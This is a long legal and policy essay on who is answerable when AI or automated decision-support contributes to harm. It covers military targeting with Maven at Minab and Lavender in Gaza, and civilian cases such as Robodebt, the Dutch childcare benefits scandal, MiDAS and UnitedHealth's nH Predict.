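The findings went to Central Command in April and stayed there. CNN reported in July that the military had not ordered the usual third stage of its damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. One source said Central Command had "locked down" the investigation. Only a few officers could see what the interviews had revealed, although it might have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid another mistake.

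A US official gave CNN a different explanation. According to the official, the investigation was meant to replace the third stage because the case needed someone independent of Central Command and the agencies involved in the strike. The official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. That is plausible, since the DIA's entry was so old. But an investigation loses much of its independence if the command whose officers created the coordinates can hold the findings for months.

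Politicians have repeatedly asked for the report. In July, more than two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified version, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). President Trump, who initially blamed Iran, said in June, "I don't think it was us." A United Nations mission has since found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, a finding the State Department rejected as not credible.

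In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, although it had been nearly complete for months. EconoTimes found on 23 October that the Pentagon had still not announced a release date. Nobody is publicly known to have been disciplined.

The military has moved faster before. It took responsibility for the Kabul strike in less than a month, although it punished nobody. After the strike on the Afghan medical facility, it published a redacted report within seven months and disciplined 16 people, none of whom faced criminal charges. After the Belgrade bombing, the CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined six others. Those penalties fell on the organisation that had supplied the wrong target, not on the crew that bombed it, so people other than the last to act can be held responsible.

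Calling Maven a tool has not made anyone answerable for Minab so far. Saying that a human decided helps the victims' families only if the military also says who that person was, what they knew and who arranged the work. Without a published report, the families cannot tell whether the approver was careless or had no reasonable chance to find the error.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Reports from Gaza describe a far more routine task for the people approving targets. For *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked up to 37,000 people. A separate system, the Gospel, marks buildings.

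About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system right about 90% of the time. Officers then spent around 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. One officer said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

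This check could catch only women listed by mistake, because the officers assumed that the armed groups had no female members. A man whom Lavender had wrongly marked would pass. One source said that the developers had included civil defence workers in the training data as if they were Hamas operatives. An officer who saw only the name, the score and the sex could not detect that, even with ten minutes.

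At an error rate of 10%, a list of 37,000 people contains about 3,700 who do not belong on it. This figure does not show how many people died by mistake, since the military did not attack everyone on the list. At 20 seconds a name, a single officer could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. That small amount of work would be enough to support the statement that a person had reviewed every name.

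The Israeli military disputed this account in a reply to The Guardian. "Information systems are merely tools for analysts in the target identification process," it said. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. Its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful.

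The military's reply mainly describes what the rules require, while Abraham's sources described what officers did. Both accounts could be accurate if officers ignored the rules or commanders interpreted them loosely. The sources are anonymous, but there are six of them and they had worked inside the system, so the military would need more than a statement of its directives to refute them. A log of how long analysts spent on each name and which files they opened would be much better evidence, but the military has not published one.

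In November 2023 the Israeli military said on its website that the Gospel produces recommendations for analysts, and that the goal is a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. A match is good evidence only if the analysts, like DWP's employees, reach their conclusions without seeing the recommendation. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, has said that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that an AI system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. Few organisations could hire enough independent analysts to match that increase.

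In Abraham's account, people made some of the most important choices without software. His sources said that commanders permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant, and more than 100 in strikes on some senior militant commanders. The military replied that it assesses the expected harm to civilians separately for each strike. If the sources are right, blaming Lavender for those deaths would be as misleading as blaming only the officer with 20 seconds to review the target, because somebody more senior had decided how many civilian deaths to accept for a low-ranking target.

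Developers have a weaker defence in Gaza than in Minab. Palantir can say that the DIA supplied the false label, but Lavender produced its own labels from training data and a threshold that people in the Israeli military had chosen. According to Abraham's sources, lowering the threshold added names to the list, so whoever set it, unlike the officer approving the names, helped determine how many people the army would treat as militants.

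Lavender's errors are also harder to expose. Anyone with a satellite image can see that the building in Minab was a school, but outsiders can rarely establish whether a particular man belonged to an armed group. Israel is not known to have disciplined anyone for approving a target that Lavender marked.

The Israeli military can act quickly when an error is plain. In April 2024 its drones killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen, which had coordinated its movements with the military. Within four days, the military had dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders. But a family in Gaza that suspects that Lavender wrongly marked a relative would first have to find out whether his name was in the database and what score he had, and only the military can tell them.

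## War crimes law and the person who approves a target

Even if the Pentagon named the officer who approved the strike on the Minab school and published everything that officer saw, a court would have to decide whether the approval was a crime. A prosecutor must prove a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind (mens rea) and, for some crimes, that the act caused the harm.

Rona's *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) points out that an unlawful attack is not always a war crime. The rules on targeting bind states, which can break them through carelessness, whereas criminal law applies to individuals and depends largely on what they knew and intended. Boothby's *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026) finds that the strike appears to have broken two rules of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war. One forbids attacks on civilians and the other forbids attacks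 on civilian objects such as schools. The United States and Iran never ratified the treaty, but Boothby, a former British air force lawyer, thinks these two rules bind every state. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) also treats the strike as unlawful on its face. It adds that the United States considers an attack lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was military.

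### The act and its consequences

The act is easy to prove against an approver. For autonomous weapons, the lawyer Paola Gaeta has questioned whether an attack that results from a system's failure is the commander's act, according to Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. This doubt is weaker when a system only recommends a target, because a person must approve the attack before it happens. An army that insists a human made the decision has therefore conceded the act, which is the first thing a prosecutor must prove. Causation is no harder to prove. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), does not require a death if the charge is directing an attack at civilians.

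A commander who orders a particular strike is in much the same position as the person who approves the target. If he only set the pace or the threshold, the prosecutor has to connect that policy to a particular unlawful attack.

Developers are much harder to convict. An engineer who wrote ranking software years before a war did not direct an attack, so the more likely charge is helping someone else commit a crime. Under the Rome Statute, the helper must have acted "for the purpose of facilitating" that crime, and an engineer who only knew that the software made mistakes did not act for that purpose. Bo expects causation to depend on what the developer could foresee, and warns that this may be impossible to establish if the system is opaque.

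The developer can also argue that a human was supposed to catch the mistake. This is a good defence if the approver had the time and information to do so, but not if the developer knew that approvers spent 20 seconds on each name. Bo cites Jonathan Kwik's idea of a "forced error", a human mistake that earlier choices in the system made inevitable. The people who made those choices should not be able to use an approver's forced error as a defence.

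### A sincere mistake

The Rome Statute makes it a crime to attack civilians or civilian objects "intentionally". When ICC judges confirmed charges against two Congolese militia leaders in 2008, they held that the crime of attacking civilians requires direct intent, meaning the attacker must have meant to hit civilians.

An officer who believes a screen that labels a school as a naval building intends to hit the building, but not to hit a school. The statute excuses a mistake of fact if it shows that the person lacked the required state of mind. It does not require the mistake to be reasonable, so even a foolish belief excuses her if the court accepts that she held it. The recommendation helps her here too, because it is written evidence of why she believed it.

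Just Security's analysis concludes that an error from stale database entries falls well short of intent. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Bo is less sure. She agrees that failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She finds the failure at Minab so plain that those responsible could hardly deny at least accepting the risk. Courts do infer intent from conduct, but haste or misplaced trust explains a skipped check better than a wish to kill children does, so her argument is much stronger for recklessness than for intent.

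Lavender's error rate makes the same problem more uncomfortable. Suppose an officer approves 100 names from a list that he knows is wrong about one person in ten. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are militants is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. He can be practically certain that he has approved attacks on civilians, yet truthfully say that each man was probably a militant.

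A prosecutor could argue that the Rome Statute also treats people as intending a consequence if they know it will occur in the ordinary course of events. But a court that required direct intent and judged each attack separately would probably acquit the person who approved the targets. Under that approach, approving a longer list would not make that person guiltier, even though it makes civilian deaths more certain.

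### If recklessness is enough

Recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk. In 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the siege of Sarajevo. The judges held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly but not negligently. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) applies a similar standard to Minab, describing serious violations as war crimes if individuals commit them deliberately or recklessly.

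American military law also has the lesser offence of dereliction of duty, which covers negligence. In the table, the person who approved the school as a target is assumed to be an American officer with a duty to verify targets.

| What the officer knew | Crime that requires intent | Crime that includes recklessness | Dereliction of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The building was a school | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
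| The data might be wrong, and she could have checked it | Probably not guilty | Guilty if the risk was unjustified | Probably guilty |
| She had no doubts, but a careful officer would have checked | Not guilty | Not guilty | Probably guilty |
| She had no doubts and no means of checking | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Bo and Just Security both published in March, when the strike seemed to belong in the third row. If CNN's sources are right that senior officials bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, those officials belong in the second row. A general warning is enough to establish recklessness if the check is easy and the strike can be delayed.

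The risk must still be unjustified, and this condition protects many honest decisions. A commander whose troops are under missile attack may have to fire at a launcher based on an hour-old report. If the law punished commanders whenever such a report was wrong, they would hesitate even when delay would lead to more deaths.

A recklessness standard could also lead courts to blame the wrong person. Bo asks whether courts will wrongly hold operators responsible for taking known risks. An officer who approves a name from Lavender in 20 seconds takes such a risk, but so does the commander who lets him adopt the list without examining the intelligence. The commander can order a proper check, while the officer may only be able to object. Prosecuting the officer alone would make him a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system he had little control over, and could send him to prison.

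The standard that applies depends on which court holds the trial. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the Rome Statute, so the ICC could try the Minab case only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case, and the United States could veto a referral. Palestine has joined, and the ICC opened an investigation there in 2021, so an officer who approved Lavender's names is more likely to face the stricter test of intent. For Minab, the most realistic charge is dereliction, according to Just Security's analysis. Dereliction is a much less serious charge and applies only to uniformed personnel, not to Palantir's engineers or any civilian intelligence analysts.

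### The duty to check

Under Additional Protocol I, anyone who plans an attack or decides on it must do everything feasible to confirm that the target is military. This duty is broader than the tool claim suggests, because it also covers planners. Lawyers widely regard the duty as binding even on states that have not ratified the treaty.

What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. According to Just Security's analysis, the duty is hard to reconcile with using years-old data for a fixed site visible in commercial satellite images. Amnesty International (2026) found that the attack directly struck the school and 12 other structures in the adjacent compound, so planners had only 13 buildings to check.

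Software can raise the standard by making more checks feasible. In her Asser Institute comments, Bo says that such platforms let planners choose their data sources, flag old data and prompt further verification. She argues that failing to configure them properly would itself breach the duty. Her argument usefully extends the duty to whoever sets up the system. Bloomberg's sources said, however, that Maven did not flag the stale intelligence. If Maven lacked that feature, planners could not have switched it on, but they still had to find another way to check.

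The duty also continues after the first missile. Three missiles hit the school compound, and the second reportedly struck a prayer room where the principal had moved the surviving pupils. Just Security's analysis raises the question of whether anyone reassessed the target between strikes. If officers had seen children leaving the building, relying on an old database would no longer excuse the next launch. If they had already programmed all three missiles, the question is why the plan left no chance to stop.

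### Why software is nobody's subordinate

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of crimes that his forces commit if he had effective control over them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish the crimes. Bo notes that many people hope this doctrine will close the gap for autonomous weapons, but Alessandra Spadaro argued in 2023 that a weapon is not a subordinate. The doctrine presupposes that someone under the commander has committed a crime, but a machine cannot commit one because it has no mens rea, and the commander cannot punish it.

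Command responsibility seems more promising for decision support because the commander has human subordinates, but it applies only if those subordinates committed a crime. If they sincerely believed the recommendation, they did not commit a crime that requires intent, so the doctrine does not make their commander liable either.

According to Just Security's analysis, command responsibility is unlikely at Minab for another reason: a commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. The Rome Statute applies that test to civilian superiors, but military commanders can be liable if they should have known. The lower standard does not help the prosecution, because command responsibility still requires a crime by a subordinate, which is missing here. Where recklessness suffices, it would be simpler to charge the commander with a crime of his own, for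 ordering strikes from a list he knew nobody had checked.

Bo expects omissions to become more important as people move from carrying out attacks to supervising machines. An omission is generally criminal only if the person had a duty to act, and a prosecutor must show what would have happened if the person had acted. The Rome Statute provides for command responsibility but has no general rule on omissions.

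At Minab the omissions go back years. The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 recorded the change, but later reviewers left the entry as it was. They could hardly have known that a strike would follow, so a war crimes charge would be far-fetched. Dereliction of duty is more plausible. According to Just Security's analysis, a court-martial could follow if investigators can tie the failure to update the data to a specific individual. That may be the hardest part, because several people reviewed the entry over several years.

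### Legal review before first use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether international law would forbid the use of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Software that only advises is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, but "means or method" is broader, and a system that proposes 1,000 targets a day changes how an army fights more than a new type of shell does. In a 2020 article, Klaudia Klonowska examined the case for reviewing decision-support systems.

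Such a broad reading would also cover maps and email. It could sensibly be limited to software that proposes particular people or objects to attack. That would include Lavender and the Gospel, and Maven when it is used to recommend targets, but not a program that summarises documents.

Reviewers would then need a standard. Bo asks whether an error rate of 50% or 70% would make a system inherently indiscriminate, and finds no agreement among states. She adds that an accuracy figure from one set of data may not hold in a new conflict. With advisory systems, the number of wrongful attacks also depends on the people who check the output. In the invented benefits office, the same software led to 70 wrongful stops or 20, depending on how long the officer had for each case. Reviewers who tested Lavender without testing the 20-second check would miss much of the danger.

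A review of Maven could have established whether the system showed users the age of its data and whether they knew that age, though it would not have found the wrong entry for one building in Minab. The United States is not bound by Article 36 but has its own policy of reviewing new weapons. According to Bo, Gaeta suggests that if Article 36 also binds individuals, people who seriously neglect a review could be criminally responsible. That would cover officials whom the other rules miss, but it is an ambitious reading because the treaty places the duty on states.

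### Heller, Bo and the mistakes people already make

Kevin Jon Heller doubts that these problems are special to AI. In the 2023 article that Bo's replies to, he argues that biases and negative emotions make human soldiers poor at choosing targets, and he expects autonomous weapons to be more accurate. A soldier who fires at a civilian vehicle, genuinely believing it is a tank, commits no war crime, and neither does the operator of a normally reliable missile that malfunctions. Heller concludes that an accountability gap for autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the gap that already exists for human soldiers.

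Bo replies that nobody can make this comparison properly, partly because statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. More fundamentally, she rejects the division into human and machine errors, because people choose the training data and target profiles, and the output then shapes what other people decide. She thinks the speed and scale of systems such as Lavender give them even greater potential for error than autonomous weapons. She also denies that the existing gap is inevitable. It persists partly because the law mainly punishes intended harm and governments lack the will to pursue the rest.

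Heller is right that you cannot blame a technology for a gap without comparing it with the alternative. But his comparison depends on whether a "larger" gap means a higher error rate or more errors. Suppose analysts working alone choose 100 targets and get 20 wrong, while analysts with software choose 1,000 and get 100 wrong. The error rate has halved, but there are five times as many wrongful attacks for which nobody is guilty. Armies in Gaza and Iran have used AI to produce far more targets, so the number of errors matters at least as much as the rate.

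Bo's argument supports a general reform more than a special rule for AI, because if the law is too lenient about mistakes, it is too lenient even when no software is involved. *'Mistakes' in War* (2024), by the law professor Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, gives a good reason for general reform. In a passage that Bo quotes, they describe how the person preparing a strike can feel that the commander demanded an unrealistic casualty estimate, while the commander can believe that he acted on good information. Both can blame flawed intelligence. Hathaway and Khan suggest that the word "mistake" can conceal failures of the whole process.

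A recommendation gives everyone in that chain one more thing to blame. It could also leave better evidence than a conversation between two officers would, if the system records what it recommended, what data it used, and who opened which file.

### A finding against a state

In its report of 17 September 2026 (A/HRC/63/61), the UN fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to accuse the United States of the war crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack", as quoted in Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026). The mission received no answers from the United States and had no access to the full results of the Pentagon's inquiry. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a conviction.

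Rona (2026) says in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission attributed the attack to a reckless failure to verify the target but could have argued its case more fully. The Opinio Juris post is more critical, although its author has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict.

The mission's term "indiscriminate" is difficult to apply here because it usually describes an attack that nobody has aimed at a specific military target, such as shells fired blindly into a town. Yet the mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. A precise strike on the wrong building looks more like a mistaken attack on a civilian object. The term makes sense if the attackers fired without caring what the building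 was, which fairly describes people who ignored a warning about their data but not people who had no reason to doubt it.

The finding also names a country but no individuals. People go to prison for war crimes, while a state that breaks the laws of war owes reparation. Human Rights Watch says reparation includes compensation and rehabilitation, and that the state must also investigate and, where appropriate, prosecute. Under a 1907 Hague convention that the United States has ratified, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do in war, so the victims' families would not have to identify the approver or prove mens rea. It would not matter whether the analyst, the officer or the software made the error, because the United States launched the missiles.

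The families would have difficulty finding a court. The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states that have consented, and American courts generally reject claims over combat abroad. The American position on good faith could also defeat a claim if a judge accepted that the officers' belief was reasonable.

### War torts

States sometimes pay without admitting a violation. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The United States prosecuted nobody. In 1996 it agreed to pay the families of the Iranian victims $61.8 million, with $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each other victim.

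In *War Torts* (2022), Rebecca Crootof proposes requiring states to make such payments for the civilian harm they cause in armed conflict, whether the attack was unlawful or a lawful accident. Similarly, under ordinary law, a driver who has committed no crime must still pay for the injuries she causes. Crootof's plan would cover the case in the last row of the table, where an officer did everything possible and a civilian died anyway. It would also make the tool claim useless as a defence, since a state would owe the same amount whoever or whatever made the mistake.

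Whether payments would make armies more careful depends on their size. At the 1996 rates, payments for the 156 deaths at Minab would total between $23 million and $47 million. The American military spends more than $800 billion a year, so even the higher figure is about half an hour's spending. A payment from the general treasury would also cost the command that skipped the check nothing. Taking the money from that command's budget would give it more reason to check a recent photograph of the target.

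Some people will object that this puts a price on killing civilians. That is a real risk if governments pay to avoid a criminal inquiry, so a payment should never settle the question of guilt. But most families now get neither money nor a trial. The more serious obstacle is that the states that bomb most would have to agree to the scheme, and they have the most to lose from it.

A family in Gaza would face a further problem. A state would presumably owe nothing for killing a militant, and it could say that Lavender had identified the dead man as one. The compensation scheme would need to presume that he was a civilian unless the military produced evidence that he was a militant. An army whose only records were a score and a 20-second approval would then have to pay.

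## Agencies and insurers that said a human decided

Unlike the families in Gaza, people who lose a benefit or an insurance claim usually get a letter and can often take the sender to court. These civilian cases therefore show more about what the software produced, what a person did with it, what the institution said about it, and who finally paid or was held responsible.

### An average that became a debt

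Australia's Robodebt scheme used arithmetic, not AI. Between 2015 and 2019, its software spread the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what people on benefits had declared. For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lose her job and claim benefits. Her average over the full year would be A$1,000 a fortnight, so even if she truthfully declared no income while unemployed, she would appear to have hidden A$13,000.

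Before Robodebt, officers investigated many such mismatches themselves, for instance by asking the employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to explain the mismatch, sometimes for work she had done years earlier. The department said its first letter was a request for information, not a debt notice. On this account, the software was a tool that only flagged a mismatch, and the recipient was the human who could correct it. If she did not reply, or no longer had her payslips, the system could calculate a debt from the average without any officer examining it.

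In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no valid basis for such a debt against Deanna Amato. Her entitlement depended on what she had earned each fortnight, which an average could not show. A year later the government agreed to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation.

The judge who approved that settlement in 2021 thought a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, later obtained internal documents. According to its 2023 report, lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, and the submission Cabinet approved in 2015 did not mention averaging.

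With this evidence, the claimants appealed against their own settlement. They now alleged misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. The government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Its attorney-general, Rowland, called the scheme "illegal and immoral" in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*. Federal Court judge Beach (2026) set aside part of the 2021 orders and approved the new settlement in June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, which averages A$3,800 each. The scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

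The averaging was just as unlawful in 2021 as in 2026, but by 2026 the evidence of what officials knew had changed. That change apparently led to several hundred million dollars for the people they had harmed.

Taxpayers paid all of it. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that the Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission: five officials and Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. The anti-corruption commission first declined to investigate and started only in April 2025, according to The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026).

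In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) found serious corrupt conduct by two of the officials, and none by Morrison or the other three. According to Kate Chaney's *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by an independent MP, Mark Withnell intentionally misled officers of another department while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the government's ombudsman in 2017. Another independent MP, Andrew Wilkie (2026), said that many people would find it hard to reconcile the lack of criminal referrals with the harm.

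Both findings concern what officials told other officials, not the debts. Someone who designed the same scheme but described it honestly would not have been corrupt on these grounds, even though recipients would have got the same letters. But an honest description might well have stopped the scheme, because Cabinet would have had to change the law or drop the averaging.

### Why a court can cancel a decision and blame nobody

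The Amato case ended with an invalid debt and no one found at fault. This is a normal result in administrative law, which governs how public bodies may use their powers. Three administrative law rules matter most for AI recommendations.

Officials may not hand over a power the law gave them. In a 1970 English case, by coincidence also named *Lavender*, a company wanted to dig for sand and gravel on farmland. The housing minister had a policy of refusing permission whenever the agriculture minister objected, and refused it here. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision, even though the housing minister issued it. A benefits office that makes its officers follow every recommendation has the same problem, because its contractor in effect makes the decisions. An officer's approval does not help the office if she was not free to withhold it.

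This objection fails if legislation authorises the computer to decide. Australian social security law authorised this, so automation alone did not make Robodebt unlawful.

A second rule allows officials who have discretion to follow a general policy, but not to let it replace their judgement. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each, and a ministry refused it a grant because its policy excluded items under £25. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because the ministry was entitled to have such a policy as long as it would listen to anyone with something new to say. An office could likewise adopt a system's recommendations as its starting point, provided a claimant's evidence could change the result. The rule is of little use where the law leaves no discretion, as on the question of whether Amato owed the money.

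Agencies must often also give reasons. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that welfare recipients are entitled to a hearing before their payments stop, and that whoever decides should state the reasons and the evidence. A claimant can disprove a reason like "you have moved abroad" but not "the system recommended it". The Netherlands' highest administrative court, the Council of State, went further in 2017, holding that a government relying on software to assess nitrogen pollution had to publish the software's choices, data and assumptions, because otherwise nobody could challenge the result.

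If an agency breaks one of these rules, a court can usually cancel the decision regardless of what the official was thinking. The decision may be just as invalid if an honest officer had 20 seconds for the file as if a lazy one had ten minutes. This helps the claimant, who can recover her payments without proving that anyone was at fault. But the judge then doesn't need to find out who allowed the officer only 20 seconds, and the agency may be free to reach the same result again by a proper procedure.

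In England and Australia, an invalid decision does not by itself entitle anyone to damages for the distress or lost home that followed. The victim needs a further claim, such as misfeasance, and evidence of fault, which the court that ruled the decision invalid did not need.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority accused tens of thousands of parents of wrongly claiming childcare benefits. From 2013 it scored applications for risk using a model trained on past cases, and one factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official then checked the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the official received no explanation of the score, so the human reviewing an application did not know why the model had flagged it.

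The model influenced whom the authority investigated, but the ruinous repayments resulted from the authority's interpretation of the law. If a parent had received €10,000 for the year and could not document €500 of her own contribution, the authority demanded the whole €10,000 back. It said the law left it no choice, and for years the Council of State agreed. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and held that the authority could weigh the consequences for the family. On this reading, officials had always had discretion but had applied a fixed rule instead. The court later acknowledged that it should have changed course sooner.

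So many people had contributed that almost everyone could blame someone else. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021, two months before an election, after which the same prime minister returned to office. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation, partly because the tax authority had immunity as an arm of the state. The data protection regulator, another part of the state, fined the authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

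Parents received compensation, starting at €30,000 each. The resignation was a kind of accountability that Robodebt never produced, but voters can judge a government only as a whole. Parents learned little from it about who had decided to include nationality in the model, or who had kept demanding full repayment after the damage was clear.

### MiDAS and the right to damages

Michigan automated accusations more fully than the Netherlands did, and its courts did more to make the state pay for them. In 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which looked for conflicts between claims and employers' records. Sometimes it did this by spreading a worker's quarterly pay evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did. It then sent the worker a questionnaire, often to an online account the worker had stopped using. If the worker didn't answer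 within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud. The state demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value, and took money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later rechecked its fraud findings. Of the roughly 40,000 that the system had made alone, 85% were wrong. Employees had taken some part in another 22,600, and 44% of those were wrong. Their involvement probably reduced errors, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. The agency could still truthfully say that a human had been involved in almost 10,000 false findings of fraud.

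Grant Bauserman, whose tax refunds the state had seized, sued in 2015 with other claimants. The state first argued that they had sued too late, and later that Michigan's constitution gave them no right to damages even if the agency had denied them a fair procedure. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed Bauserman's claim to proceed, and in 2022 it rejected the damages argument by four votes to three. The state settled for $20 million.

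*Bauserman* allows a person who lost property through an unfair procedure to claim damages from the state itself, without first establishing whether a programmer, a manager or a caseworker was at fault. A ruling that the procedure was invalid would not by itself compensate them. The three dissenting judges thought that the legislature should create any such remedy. Their objection has some force because damages come out of a public budget that legislators control. But the same state had set the penalties and seized the money, and people who had never seen the accusation against them could make little use of a right to appeal.

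### UnitedHealth and the 19th day

Private insurers are not bound by the rules for public officials, but patients have accused UnitedHealth of something very like handing over a power. Potter (2026), a former insurance executive and critic of the industry, describes the case of Gene Lokken in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Lokken, a 91-year-old with a private Medicare plan, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

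Lokken's estate and other patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023 over nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with earlier ones to estimate, among other things, how long she will need to stay in a nursing facility. In the joint *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), the patients say that UnitedHealth makes its nurses and doctors follow the estimate. The company replies that "physician medical directors, not AI" made the decisions.

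UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. A coordinator who cannot establish that care is medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 doctors. According to the memorandum, these doctors decide without relying on nH Predict, but coordinators use the program to plan patients' discharge and to help set the dates when they review whether a stay should continue.

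Even on this account, the estimate can affect coverage. A patient with an estimate of 14 days may face a review a week earlier than a similar patient with an estimate of 21. If she plainly still needs care, a careful doctor will approve continued coverage. In a borderline case, the earlier review gives the insurer an extra chance to deny it.

Potter also cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the estimate, which is less than five hours on a 20-day stay. Potter says staff who missed the target risked discipline. If the target applied to an average, a coordinator could keep one patient longer only if others left early. Even if the doctor who makes the final decision is independent, the coordinators who choose which cases reach him would still be under that pressure.

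Two widely cited figures are weaker evidence than they look. The "90% error rate" in many headlines is the share of appealed denials that patients won, and the complaint says that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At that rate, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Those appeals are very little evidence about the other 9,980 denials, especially since people with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal. A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after the insurer began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the company that runs it. But naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, so nH Predict may not have caused the increase.

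The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the patients' seven claims against UnitedHealth because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. It kept two that arise from the contract, because UnitedHealth's plan documents say that its clinical staff and physicians "make decisions" about care. The claim that a human decided is usually a defence, but here it is a promise to customers, who can sue if it was false. The court will still have to settle whether a doctor who signs a denial has made the decision if the earlier steps left him little to decide.

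The same court's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, how it evaluated coordinators, and what savings it expected. UnitedHealth must also disclose how its internal AI review board oversaw the program, but not the source code. That priority seems right, because the staff evaluations may show what happened to a coordinator who thought 14 days was too short, while the code would show how the program calculates 14 days. Robodebt's claimants did not have comparable evidence when they first settled.

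No court has yet decided whether nH Predict denied anyone care. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to request class-action status and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may slip because the court told the parties in September to propose further extensions (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

The patients could also prove that UnitedHealth broke its promise and still recover little. One way they measure damages is by the extra premium they paid for human decisions they say they did not get, according to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). The court has since let UnitedHealth add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from challenging a price that a company has filed with its regulator. If that defence succeeds, the patients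 will need another way to calculate damages.

### The presumption that the computer was right

UnitedHealth's patients can at least demand the company's documents before trial. Sub-postmasters, who run local branches of Britain's Post Office, were prosecuted for theft and false accounting because an accounting system named Horizon showed that money was missing. English criminal courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, but most of the relevant records belonged to the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu.

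An Act of 1984 had required prosecutors to show that a computer was operating properly before they could rely on its records. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this impractical and expected most computer errors to be obvious or caused by wrong data. Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999, which left the old presumption about machines in place.

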